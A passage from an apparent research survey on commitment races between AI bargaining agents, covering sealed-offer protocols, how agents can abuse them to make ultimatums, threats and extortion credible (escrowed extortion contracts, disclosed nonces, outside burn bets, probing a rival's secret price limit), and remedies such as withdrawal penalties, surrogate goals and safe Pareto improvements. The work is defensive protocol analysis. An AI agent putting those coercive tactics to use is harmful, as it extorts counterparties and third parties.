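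Every commitment in the model is fully credible, neither agent has private information, and only two agents meet at a time, so reputation plays no role. These are important omissions, but the model doesn't assume that the agents predict each other well or that their choices form an equilibrium. Most of the theorems described earlier do assume an equilibrium, so they have little bearing on agents that have misjudged each other. DiGiovanni regards dropping the equilibrium assumption as one of the most important steps towards a good theory of how AI systems bargain.

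### Choosing not to look

Alice might close her channel if she has a careful program in mind but can't yet prove that she will use it. In the meantime, Bob could commit to a high demand. He gains from that only if Alice finds out and gives in, so she shows him that she isn't listening. Once she can prove her own commitment, she opens the channel again. The danger is that Bob may do the same, and then both commit blindly.

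Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, tested whether people would choose not to see the other player's demand before making their own. The experiment had 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 15 rounds, player A demanded some of 100 points, and then player B made a demand. If the demands totaled more than 100, both players got nothing. In the main version, which 72 participants played, B first decided whether to see A's demand, and A learned of this decision before making a demand.

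In theory, B should refuse to look at A's demand, because looking gives A the first mover's advantage. If neither player sees the other's demand, an even split is the obvious guess.

| | B chose to look | B chose not to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's average demand | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Pairs that reached a deal | 76% | 93% |
| A's average earnings | 45.9 | 46.1 |
| B's average earnings | 31.2 | 46.3 |

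More than 60% of B players looked in the first round, but fewer than 15% did by the end. Poulsen suggests they had to unlearn the habit of treating information as useful. On average, A players earned no less when B players refused to look, because B players who did look often punished high demands by leaving both sides with nothing.

Not looking helped B only when A knew about it. In another version, where A couldn't see whether B had chosen to look, B players who didn't look averaged 21.4 points, compared with 33.7 for those who did, and most learned to look. Similarly, an AI agent that closes a channel has to prove that it has done so. Attested hardware might make this possible by showing that the agent's program takes no input from the other side.

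The experiment is a favourable case for closing channels because only one side could close them and 50 points each was an obvious split. In the dispute over computing time, two agents that refused to look would still have demanded a total of 117 hours when only 100 were available.

### How verification delay affects collisions

Two agents can clash by accident because verifying what the other has done takes time. Faster verification would seem to help. The following model is an illustration and doesn't come from any published work.

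Two agents are dividing 100 points. Each plans to lock in a demand for 60 at a random moment within the next *W* seconds. If one of them first verifies that the other has locked in, it takes 40 instead. Verification takes *d* seconds, so if they lock in less than *d* seconds apart, neither knows about the other in time and both get nothing. The chance of such a collision is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{W}\right)^2.$$

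If the agents act within 10 seconds and verification takes 1 second, they collide 19% of the time. Cutting verification to 0.1 second reduces collisions to about 2% and raises each agent's average from 40.5 points to 49.

However, the agents have no reason to keep choosing random moments over the whole 10 seconds. Suppose agent 1 locks in immediately while agent 2 still picks a random moment. With a delay of 1 second, agent 1 collides 10% of the time and averages 54 points. With a delay of 0.1 second, it collides 1% of the time and averages 59.4. Faster verification makes locking in early safer, but agent 2 can do the same. If both pick random moments within the first second, the chance of a collision with the shorter delay is back to 19%, because it depends only on the ratio of *d* to *W*, and if both lock in immediately, they always collide.

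Agents that foresee all this would act immediately only some of the time. Suppose the 10 seconds consist of rounds that each last as long as verification takes. At the start of a round, each agent can lock in or wait to see what the other has done. If nobody has locked in by the end, they split the points evenly. In the equilibrium that treats the agents alike, the results are:

| Verification takes | Rounds | Chance of a collision | Each agent averages |
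| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 1 | 4% | 48.0 |
| 5 seconds | 2 | 8% | 46.2 |
| 1 second | 10 | 19% | 40.3 |
| 0.1 second | 100 | 20% | 40.0 |

Faster verification now makes things worse because it allows more rounds. If there is one round, an agent that waits can expect an even split unless the other locks in. With many rounds, it has to get through all the later ones before reaching that split, so waiting is worth less and agents lock in more readily. When verification takes 0.1 second, each agent locks in with probability one third in the first round, and the race is almost always over within a second. On average, each agent gets what it would have got by conceding 60 points to the other.

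The agents could avoid collisions by agreeing to a coin toss to decide who goes first, or by reading a shared record of the order of their commitments. Each could then demand 60 unless the record shows that the other committed earlier. This works even if verification is slow, though whoever controls the record can sell first place. It also requires both agents to include the exception. An agent that proves in advance that it has left out the exception can expect the other to yield, so the agents may end up racing to prove that instead.

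### What cheaper verification changes

Easier verification makes the first step of Kokotajlo's argument more plausible, since fewer agents will mistake a real commitment for a bluff. But a target can also use it to prove, before anyone has threatened it, that it refuses unfair demands or that it isn't listening.

The reward for committing first grows for the same reason. If committing also becomes easier, it will be worthwhile in smaller deals, and more agents will have a reason to try to commit first.

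For the third step, the kind of commitment that agents can verify matters more than the price. A limit on spending is easy to check today, but a program that weighs several ideas of fairness and makes sensible exceptions is much harder to check. As long as that gap lasts, an agent with a crude demand can bind itself at once, while a more thoughtful agent is still looking for a way to prove what it will do. Better verification of complex programs would make it easier for agents to commit early to flexible rules instead of fixed demands.

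The model suggests that speed alone does little to help with clashes once agents adjust to it. A trusted way to settle the order of commitments, or to make overlaps less harmful, would help more.

### Assistants that commit for their users

A race can also develop among agents that have never thought about commitment, because the companies that make them compete for customers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) warns of an "arms race" in the commitments that AI assistants can make and carry out. Assistants that are better at committing will more often get their users what they want, possibly by harming other people's interests. From a user's point of view, the most successful assistants will be the ones that "commit the fastest and the hardest".

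In their example, two people, Rita and Robert, want different restaurants, job candidates or suppliers. If Rita's assistant commits first, Robert has to accept its choice or stop dealing with it. Over time he may trust Rita less, perhaps without either of them realising that her assistant is the cause. This matters little when friends are choosing a restaurant, but much more if Rita and Robert are elected representatives dividing public money between education and social care, especially if they leave the details to their assistants.

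The same abilities could help users cooperate. Gabriel and colleagues note that assistants negotiating over matters such as trade or carbon credits could search through far more possible agreements than people can in face-to-face talks, and then bind both sides to the result.

In a large network of agents, a few commitments could set off many others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such a cascade could do far more damage than the first commitments alone. It recommends research on agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. An assistant known to renegotiate would be less likely to end up in a ruinous fight but would win fewer standoffs for its user. A company that sells assistants therefore has little reason to add this ability unless its competitors do the same.

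## Protocols that bind agents to sealed offers

If two agents each fix an offer before seeing the other's, neither gains by being first. That makes sealed offers attractive for agents that would otherwise race to commit, and several recent protocols use them or something similar.

These protocols build on standards that AI agents already use. As *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) explains, Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other, hand over tasks and exchange messages. UCP and ACP cover shopping, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent show that its owner has authorised a payment. But *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) points out that an agent still has no standard way to get a binding, priced commitment from an agent it doesn't know.

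### Sealed bids over A2A

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes an extension to the A2A protocol, which more than 150 organisations have adopted. The extension sets rules for two kinds of negotiation, and a proxy, a small program between the agents, blocks messages that break those rules.

In the sealed-bid auction, each bid contains a task number, the bidder's name, the amount and a hash. The proxy shows bids only to the auctioneer. After bidding closes, each bidder resends the amount with a random number, called a nonce, and the two must match the hash. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

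The hash stops bidders from changing their bids, but the auctioneer can read each bid as it arrives. If the bids are 90 and 65, an auctioneer working for the seller could have an accomplice bid 89, and the winner would pay 89 instead of 65. The extension also has no signatures, payments or penalties, so a winner can refuse to pay.

In the second kind of negotiation, the agents take turns making offers, and the number of turns is fixed at the start. Each offer states what share of each item the sender wants. An agent that lowers its demand two turns in a row has to give a reason.

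Under another rule, the shares in the two agents' latest offers can't add up to more than the whole. This was probably meant to stop a single offer from allocating more than the whole. Taken literally, though, it gives a large advantage to the agent that makes the first offer. If agent 1 asks for 90% of an item, the proxy blocks any counter-offer in which agent 2 asks for more than 10%. Until agent 1 lowers its demand, agent 2 can only settle for 10% or leave.

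Albayaydh and Zhao tested two small Llama models, with 30 trials per condition. In the bargaining task, each agent valued a different item more, so an even split of both items achieved only 75% of the maximum joint value. One model averaged 68% of that maximum in free conversation, 76% with the rules and 78% when the proxy enforced them. The other averaged 71%, 84% and 83%. In the auction, the item always went to the agent that valued it most, but the winning bid equaled the winner's true value in all 30 trials with one model and in only one trial with the other. The experiments did not test the hash and reveal.

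### AESP and its payment commitment

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol, in which agents negotiate through encrypted messages for up to 10 rounds or 24 hours by default. The encryption hides offers from outsiders, but the other agent can read them immediately.

When both agents accept, the software computes a hash of the final offer. The agents can link this hash to a payment commitment with nine fields: the buyer's and seller's addresses, the item, the price, the currency, the delivery deadline, an arbitrator, whether escrow is required, and a nonce. No field is reserved for the hash, so it would presumably go in the item description.

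In AESP, both agents sign the payment commitment, but they can still cancel until the money is in escrow, which an outside contract handles. Wang's code includes 208 software tests, but the paper does not yet report how well AESP blocks unauthorised payments or how much delay it adds.

An agent using AESP could support an ultimatum with its certificate, which is signed by its owner and states the most the agent may spend without asking. A buyer's agent with a limit of $3,000 could show the certificate to a seller, much like the house buyer's agent in Schelling's example. The seller shouldn't rely on the limit too much, because the owner can approve a larger payment from a phone.

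### Other proposals

The first draft of Sharma's protocol PACT, from July 2026, is for agents that bid for work. The buyer announces the task, a maximum price and a bid deadline. Each seller submits a signed hash that covers its price, a nonce and the size of the bond it would post as security. After the deadline the sellers reveal these values, and the seller with the lowest price gets the job and is paid the second-lowest price. Unlike the auctioneer in the A2A extension, the buyer can't read the bids while they are still coming in. Sharma advises against free-form negotiation between unattended agents because one could manipulate the other through its messages.

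A seller posts its bond only after winning, so the sealed bid alone puts none of its money at risk. In September, Sharma removed the auction from the second draft because it is separate from settlement and other work already covers it. The new draft focuses on what each side owes if the work is wrong. In its example, a job costs $180, the seller posts a bond of $18, and the contract caps the seller's loss at $180.

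*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) proposes that agents first check whether their secret price limits overlap, learning only yes or no. Each agent then attaches to every offer a proof that the offer respects the agent's limit. An agent able to repeat the check with different limits could find the other's limit by halving the range each time. For 1,000 possible prices, ten checks would be enough.

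*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes a way to sell an invention without first revealing it to the buyer. The buyer's and seller's agents negotiate inside one piece of secure hardware, which deletes everything they discussed if they don't reach a deal.

*Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* (2025) describes the strictest of these designs, in which a sealed bid is itself an enforceable commitment to transfer a set amount, and the bidder can't withdraw or replace it.

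| Proposal | What it binds | For how long | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2A extension | The content of a bid | Until the reveal | A proxy |
| AESP | A payment | Once the money is in escrow | An outside escrow contract |
| PACT, first draft | A bid, then a payment and a bond | Until the reveal, then until the time for disputes ends | The buyer checks the bid, and a third party handles the money |
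| Device-native agents | The agent's program and price range | During the negotiation | Secure hardware |
| Secure room for inventions | What happens to the secrets | Until there is a deal or the talks fail | Secure hardware |
| Cross-chain auction | A payment | From the bid to the end of the auction | Blockchains |
| Proof-carrying contracts (Ciliberto and colleagues) | Actions | Until the job is done or the contract expires | The Airlock |

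### One negotiation from offer to settlement

The following example combines the A2A extension's messages, PACT's bid deadline and AESP's payment commitment. A and B again have $10,000 to divide. A's company will place the joint order and receive the whole discount, so A puts $10,000 in escrow to cover B's share. Each agent also deposits $500, which it loses to the other agent if it doesn't reveal its demand.

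If the demands add up to $10,000 or less, each agent gets what it asked for plus half of anything left over. Otherwise there is no joint order. To seal its demand, each agent computes

$$\text{hash} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{task}, \text{sender}, \text{demand}, \text{nonce}).$$

The hashes and nonces below are invented and shortened.

| Time | Step | Fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:00 | The task opens | task: joint-order-17; deadline: 12:00; reveal by: 12:10 |
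| 11:40 | A seals its demand | sender: A; hash: 8c41…e2 |
| 11:50 | B seals its demand | sender: B; hash: 17fa…90 |
| 12:02 | A reveals | demand: 5,200; nonce: 5b0e…77 |
| 12:05 | B reveals | demand: 4,600; nonce: c93d…14 |
| 12:20 | Both sign the payment commitment | from: A; to: B; item: share of joint-order-17; price: 4,700; currency: US dollars; deadline: 17:00; arbitrator: the supplier; escrow: yes; nonce: 02d8…b6 |
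| 15:00 | The supplier confirms the order | escrow pays 4,700 to B and returns 5,300 to A |

The demands total $9,800, so each agent gets an extra $100. Both also get their $500 deposits back.

The deposits matter because B sees A's demand before revealing its own. Suppose both had demanded only $3,000, so that each would get $5,000. B could refuse to reveal, lose $500 and ask for a new round. If A repeated its demand, B could ask for $7,000. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) proposes a similar penalty for auctions, where bidders who don't reveal their bids pay a fine to the winner.

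Another solution is to seal offers so that others can open them after enough computation, which prevents B from keeping its demand hidden. In *Sealed-bid Auctions on Blockchain with Timed Commitment Outsourcing* (2024), solvers compete to do this computation.

Some seals let B respond to A's demand without seeing it. A common alternative to a hash is the number

$$C = g^m h^r,$$

where *m* is the demand, *r* is the nonce, *g* and *h* are public numbers, and all the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. B can take A's number and publish

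$$\frac{g^{10000}}{C} = g^{10000-m}\,h^{-r}$$

as its own. B doesn't yet know what it has demanded. Once A reveals *m* and *r*, though, B can open its seal as a demand for exactly what A left. If A asked for $4,000, B gets $6,000.

*Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) warns that an auctioneer could use the same weakness to place a fake bid just below a real one, so it requires "non-malleable" seals, which prevent this. Ordinary hashes have no known weakness of this kind, and including the sender's name in the hashed message stops B from copying A's hash.

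### Testing the protocol against three abuses

**A threat to harm.** A tells B that it will buy up the part B needs unless B demands nothing. The protocol has no field for this threat and can't carry it out, so A must bind itself some other way. The protocol also doesn't stop A from making the threat. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their proxy can't detect manipulation in messages that follow the format.

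The payment commitment could help A extort B, because extortion works better when the victim believes the promise, as with ransomware. B may worry that A will take the money and buy the part anyway. A can remove that worry by offering a contract in which the "item" B pays for is A's not buying the part before Friday, with B's money held in escrow until then.

If A seals a take-it-or-leave-it demand for $9,000 and B doesn't know about it, B has no reason to ask for only $1,000. The demands will probably clash, and A will get nothing.

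In the A2A extension's other protocol, agents take turns making offers, and the number of turns is fixed. The last offer is therefore an ultimatum, unless the agents can start a new task afterwards.

A seals an irrevocable demand for $9,000 at 11:01. At 11:02 it sends B the demand and the nonce. B computes the hash and finds that it matches, which confirms that the demand is real. B hasn't sealed its own demand yet, so its best reply is to ask for $1,000.

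### When a sealed offer becomes an ultimatum

In the third abuse, A uses the protocol to prove an ultimatum. The seal keeps B from reading the offer without A's permission, but A can open it at any time. This restores the first mover's advantage that sealing was supposed to remove. PACT's first draft allows the offer to be encrypted to the auctioneer instead, but this has the same problem. The sender can reveal the offer and the random numbers used to encrypt it, and anyone can then repeat the encryption and check that the result matches.

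Early disclosure is much less dangerous if the offer isn't enforceable. With only the A2A extension, B can treat A's demand for $9,000 as a bluff. But in the cross-chain auction, a bid is irrevocable as soon as the bidder sends it, so a bidder that can prove what it bid can make a credible ultimatum.

Early disclosure can also hurt someone outside the conversation, such as the buyer. Suppose three sellers bid for a job under PACT's first draft, with costs of $60, $80 and $100, and the buyer's maximum is $180. Normally the $60 seller wins and gets $80, the second-lowest bid. If it proves to the others before they bid that it has bid $1, they know they can't win at a profit, and any cost of bidding would keep them away. With no second bid to set the price, the buyer might pay $180.

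One simple fix is to let agents replace their offers until the deadline and count only the last one. At 11:02, A can then prove only its current demand, and B can wait. To make the demand final, A would have to show it at the last moment, when B has no time to respond. This fix doesn't work if agents can't replace a bid, as in the cross-chain auction.

A public deposit behind a sealed bid also shows the highest amount the bidder could have offered, a problem that *A Sealed-bid Auction with Fund Binding* (2022) addresses. A buyer could exploit this by depositing exactly $3,000, which shows the seller its limit without disclosing a nonce. If the buyer can't add to the deposit, this is another ultimatum.

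### Offers that the sender can't prove

Since the early 2000s, cryptographers have worked on a related problem in auctions, where one bidder may order the others to bid low and demand proof that they obeyed. A "receipt-free" auction leaves bidders with no way to prove what they bid, even if they want to. The idea comes from voting, where it stops people from selling their votes.

One method changes the seal described above. Suppose A knows a secret number *x* such that *h* = *g*<sup>*x*</sup>. The published number is then *g* raised to the power *m* + *xr*, and A can open it as any demand that gives the same total. With *x* = 500, for example, a demand of 9,000 with a nonce of 7 gives

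$$9{,}000 + 500 \times 7 = 12{,}500 = 5{,}000 + 500 \times 15.$$

A can therefore open the same seal as a demand for either $9,000 or $5,000. (A real protocol would use far larger numbers.) If A shows B a demand for $9,000 with the nonce 7, B learns nothing, because A could have made that up.

The seal alone no longer binds A. A also has to send its real demand and nonce to the auctioneers before the deadline, through a channel that nobody else can tap. In the original scheme, bidders do this from a private booth. In some later schemes, the bidder and the seller create the encrypted bid together, which doesn't help if the bidder wants to convince the seller.

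Private booths are hard to provide for software agents. If A runs on its own attested hardware, the hardware could sign a report that A's program submitted $9,000. B would then have a receipt that the cryptography was meant to prevent.

Running both agents inside the protocol's own hardware would be stronger. In the travel contract of Ciliberto and colleagues, the Airlock sends the family's passport to the consulate without showing the agent its contents. A protocol could treat the nonce the same way. The hardware would seal A's demand and reveal it at 12:00, so A would never have a nonce to show.

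A can still prove its demand by placing a bet. It deposits $10,000 in an outside contract that burns the money unless the protocol reveals a demand of $9,000 from A at 12:00. B can then believe the demand without a receipt, because A would lose more by lying than it could gain from the deal. Keeping the demands hidden even after the deadline doesn't solve this, because A can bet on the payment instead, for example with a contract that burns the deposit if B receives more than $1,000.

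Receipt-free offers would still help, because A could no longer use the protocol itself to make an ultimatum for free. A would have to find $10,000 and a contract that can read the result. That may be enough to protect small deals between ordinary agents, but it wouldn't protect B from a well-funded agent that makes its money from such demands.

### Rules that limit harsh demands

A protocol can adopt other rules to make harsh demands less effective. Most of them leave honest agents somewhat worse off, and an agent can get around all of them by binding itself outside the protocol.

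| Rule | Effect on harsh demands | Cost to honest agents | Way around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All offers open at the same time | None if the sender can prove its offer early | Waiting, and a penalty for not revealing | Show the nonce |
| Only the last offer before the deadline counts | An early demand isn't final | A rush at the deadline | An outside bet on not changing the offer |
| Offers expire | The other side can wait | Long jobs need longer commitments | A program that keeps renewing the demand |
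| Either side can pay to withdraw | The sender can back down | Deals are less certain | An outside bet on not withdrawing |
| Agents can bind only payments to each other | The sender can't prove a maximum | No deposits that go to third parties | A spending cap on a bank account |
| Terms can't depend on others' commitments | Blocks schemes like the three buyers' cartel | Blocks conditional cooperation as well | Make the terms depend on something else that changes when the others commit |
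| The protocol limits how much money agents can burn | Only threats that are cheap to carry out remain credible | Smaller deposits behind promises | Burn money elsewhere |

Expiry helps B only if the deal lasts longer than A's demand. If the demand expires at 13:00 and the supplier's discount lasts until Friday, B can ignore A until 13:01. If the discount also ends at 13:00, expiry doesn't help B.

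### Paying to withdraw

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) studies contracts that either side can leave by paying the other a penalty agreed in advance. The contracts are called "leveled commitment" contracts because the penalty sets how strongly each side is bound. Sharma's first draft cites this work as a basis for PACT's bonds.

Suppose a seller agrees to provide an hour of computing time for $100, with a $40 penalty for backing out. There is a 20% chance that someone else then offers the seller $200, and the buyer can always find a replacement for $110. If the $200 offer comes, the seller takes it, pays the penalty and keeps $160. The buyer receives the $40 and pays $110 for the replacement, for a net cost of $70. On average, the seller earns $112 and the buyer pays $94, compared with the agreed price of $100.

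The contract doesn't have to list the events that justify leaving, and nobody has to verify them. But each side may wait for the other to leave first. Suppose the seller gets its $200 offer just as the buyer finds the same hour elsewhere for $50. Each would gain by paying the penalty to leave, but would gain more if the other left and paid it, so both may stay in a contract that neither wants. Even so, Sandholm and Lesser show that the right to leave can raise both sides' expected payoffs and make some deals possible that a fully binding contract would not.

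A right to withdraw also weakens ultimatums. Suppose A and B are dividing $10,000, and A has sealed a demand for $9,000 and shown it to B. Either agent can withdraw its demand by paying the other $2,000, and there is time for another round, which both expect to end in an even split. If B now seals a demand for $5,000, both get nothing unless one of them withdraws. If A withdraws, it pays $2,000 and expects $5,000 from the next round, leaving it with $3,000. If B withdraws to accept A's terms, it loses $1,000, because it pays $2,000 to get $1,000. Only A has a reason to back down, so B can safely refuse A's demand.

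The penalty can't be too small, or agents will withdraw whenever they dislike what the reveal shows. In the example exchange, B got $4,700 and might hope for $5,000 in a new round, so any penalty above $300 is enough to stop B from withdrawing. A penalty above $5,000 would make A's demand final again. That range is wide, but a designer usually won't know the numbers so well.

### Who gets the penalty

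The credibility of a commitment depends heavily on who receives the money if the agent breaks it. Suppose A promises to deliver goods to B and will owe B $2,500 if it doesn't. B wants the goods, so it has no reason to waive the penalty, and the promise is credible.

Suppose A threatens to buy up the part B needs, and will owe B $2,500 if it doesn't carry out the threat. The threat isn't credible, because if B refuses to give in, A can ask B to cancel the penalty, and B will agree to avoid a $20,000 shortage. An ultimatum fails in the same way. If A has to pay B a penalty for accepting less than $9,000, B can cancel the penalty and offer an even split.

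Penalties paid to the other agent therefore support promises much better than threats or ultimatums, because an agent who would be hurt by the other's commitment can release the other from it. If the money goes to a third party or is destroyed, the target can no longer do this.

In PACT's second draft, however, anything left of a seller's bond after compensation and costs goes by default to a "sink" that belongs to neither side. Sharma explains that paying it to the buyer would give the buyer a reason to invent complaints. A protocol could deal with both problems by paying the other side only up to its actual loss and limiting what can go to the sink.

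Such a limit works best against threats that are expensive to carry out. A's threat to buy up the part is credible only with a penalty above $2,000, so B can ignore it if agents can burn at most $1,000 and have no other way to bind themselves. The limit would not stop a threat that costs A only $500 to carry out. It would also prevent an honest seller from posting a $5,000 deposit to reassure a new customer, unless the deposit goes to the customer when the seller breaks its word.

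Promises to pay the other side also can't serve as ultimatums. If A binds itself to pay B $3,000, B knows it will get at least that much, but A is still free to pay more. A needs a cap on its spending to prove that it won't.

### Conditions on other commitments

Banning terms that depend on other agents' commitments would stop the three buyers from rigging their auction, but it would also ban the commitments that let agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

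A better rule is to allow such terms only in documents that all the affected parties sign. AESP's payment commitment works this way for two agents, binding neither until both have signed. The three buyers could still sign a joint contract that harms the seller, so the rule would have to count the seller as an affected party.

Sealing makes these conditions harder to use, because a program can't respond to a commitment it can't read. Early disclosure removes this obstacle too, because once A gives B's program the demand and nonce, the program can check them against the hash and respond automatically.

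### Binding oneself outside the protocol

Almost every escape in the table relies on an outside commitment that the protocol can't control. A protocol could ask each agent to declare that it has none, but an agent can't prove that it hasn't signed something elsewhere. The most the protocol can do is punish a false declaration if the commitment is discovered. A threatener has to show its target the commitment, so B would often have the evidence, but B might not want to use it. If A's outside contract will burn $10,000 unless B accepts $1,000, a complaint might punish A but wouldn't get B a better deal.

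Requiring human approval helps somewhat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that owners approve irreversible or high-value transactions, and that contracts name arbitrators and specify cancellation periods. An agent that has to wait for its owner can't commit to a harsh demand within seconds, which would slow the race to commit first. Cancellation periods are less useful against an ultimatum, because cancelling a bad deal helps B only if it has time to find a better one.

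An agent inside the Airlock can't fund an outside bet or open another account unless its contract gives it a tool for that. But its owner can do both, and can tell the other side before the agents begin to negotiate.

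## Making carried-out threats less harmful

A protocol can't stop agents from making binding commitments outside it, so agents will still carry out some threats, and some demands will still clash. Another approach lets agents bargain as they otherwise would, but reduces the damage when bargaining fails.

One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes them better off in this sense, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define it for agents that bargain through programs that can read each other. Let *p* be the pair of programs the agents would have used, and *f*(*p*) the pair they use after the change. The change is a safe Pareto improvement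 if

$$U_i(f(p)) \ge U_i(p)$$

for each agent *i* and every possible pair *p*, where *U* is the agent's payoff, and if at least one agent does strictly better for at least one pair.

An agreement to split 100 points evenly is not a safe Pareto improvement, because an agent whose program would have won 60 points gets only 50. Agents that disagree about what is fair, or about who would have won, may reject an even split but still accept a safe Pareto improvement.

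### Surrogate goals

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. An AI agent decides for Bob. Suppose that Bob's leaving is worth $400 to Alice and costs Bob $600, that the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and that his agent gives in to such threats 70% of the time. (These figures are added to the example.)

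Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what he cares about. The agent then treats Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent still gives in 70% of the time.

| | Threat to run advertisements | Threat to burn $100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent gives in (70%) | Alice gains 400, Bob loses 600 | Alice gains 400, Bob loses 600 |
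| The agent refuses (30%) | Alice loses 100, Bob loses 1,000 | Alice loses 100, Bob loses nothing |
| Average | Alice gains 250, Bob loses 720 | Alice gains 250, Bob loses 420 |

Alice does equally well either way, so she has no reason to switch. Bob can give her a reason by having his agent respond the same way if she threatens to burn only $99.

Bob still loses $420 on average, because a surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion. If his agent always gave in, like the agent that hands over its coin, the surrogate goal would save him nothing. A surrogate goal helps most when the target often refuses. In the purchasing example, refusing often enough to make A's threat unprofitable could cost B almost $16,000 on average. If A threatened to burn $2,000 instead of buying up the part, the same policy would cost B about $1,400.

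Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of work on the subject. The name "surrogate goals" comes from Baumann's 2017 post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In the post's example, an agent comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres are so rare that the goal hardly affects what the agent does when nobody is threatening it. Alternatively, the agent could mind only spheres that somebody makes to carry out a threat.

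Baumann suggests letting the harm grow with the size of the sphere. A threatener who wants to raise the stakes can then threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a threat against something that matters. The agent must also keep the goal, but once it really dislikes platinum spheres, it has a reason to protect itself by dropping that goal or adopting another surrogate.

### Simulated conflict

Agents can also agree to honour the result of a simulated conflict instead of fighting a real one. Suppose two countries claim a territory worth 100 points. Country 1 would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 20 points from the fighting whether it won or not. On average, war would leave country 1 with 40 points and country 2 with 20. If they drew lots for the territory with the same odds, they would average 60 and 40.

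The lottery is safe only if both countries bargain as they would have without it. Country 2 would have accepted 25 points to avoid a war worth 20 to it, but now that it can expect 40 from the lottery, it would rather refuse.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* avoids this problem by keeping conflict harmful enough that each country has the same incentives as before. Its example is a dispute over a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each country can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Under the agreement, they write their moves on paper and reveal them at the same time, and the result determines what they actually do.

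| Country 1 | Country 2 | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| announcement | announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| navy | announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| announcement | navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| navy | navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2. A move that was better than another is still better, so the countries should choose as they would have before. Whatever they choose, neither is worse off. If both write "navy", a public coin toss decides between a real war and shared control, which gives each of them −4 on average. (The paper prints −5.5 for this case, but its own formula gives −4.)

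Most of the gain comes from an outcome the countries wouldn't reach by themselves, in which one of them controls the whole seaway. That is worth 8 to the country in control and −1 to the other. Many games have no such unused outcome. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that agents can often still find an improvement if they can pay each other or sell a bet to an outsider.

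One of their examples is a game of chicken. A crash gives each driver −9. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5, so the total is 6 unless they crash. The drivers agree to write down their moves and never to crash in reality. If both write "straight", they take a safe outcome worth 6 in total and together give 24 points to whoever has bought the bet. Each driver then ends up with −9, the same as in a crash.

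The drivers therefore have no new reason to be reckless, but the 24 points go to the buyer instead of being lost. If each driver goes straight one time in six, the buyer collects one time in 36, so the bet is worth about 0.67 points. The drivers sell the bet before they play and share the money. The scheme assumes that the buyer can't influence the drivers' moves and that the drivers don't learn the price until they have played.

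### Both remedies need verifiable commitment

Suppose country 1 loses the draw for the territory. It gets nothing if it honours the result and can expect 40 points if it goes to war, so the penalty for breaking its word must be more than 40 points. The other side only needs to see afterwards whether it kept its word. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* suggests that courts or the loss of reputation could enforce such promises. Agents might also use deposits, as long as whoever holds them can tell whether a war has started.

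A surrogate goal is harder to verify, because Alice has to know how Bob's agent will respond to a threat before she makes it. She may need to understand in detail how the agent makes decisions. Alice must also convince the agent that she will burn the money, but she can already do that with a smart contract.

The technology that makes threats credible can thus also make them less harmful. But burning money is much easier to verify today than an agent's goals, and this creates a new risk. A might have no reliable way to bind itself to buying up the part but could easily bind itself to burning $2,000. If B's agent treats the two threats alike, the surrogate goal lets A make a credible threat that it couldn't have made before.

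The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda avoids this by defining the right response as being just as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against the agent's original goal. By this standard, B's agent should also consider whether A could really have committed to the purchase, which may be hard to judge.

### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then selected and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the first version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours. In the second, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would cost. A third version of each scenario contained a pointless threat, such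 as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The models were supposed to give in equally often to the first two threats and to ignore the third.

The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer threats to burn money as it would answer ordinary threats. The researchers trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32.
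- **Three-step scaffolding.** The model first checks whether somebody is threatening to burn money. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one. Then, in a fresh conversation that contains only the rewritten version, it decides whether to give in.
- **Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator.** This adds training for the rewriting step.

The fresh conversation keeps the model from seeing that the original threat was harmless, which might make it less willing to give in.

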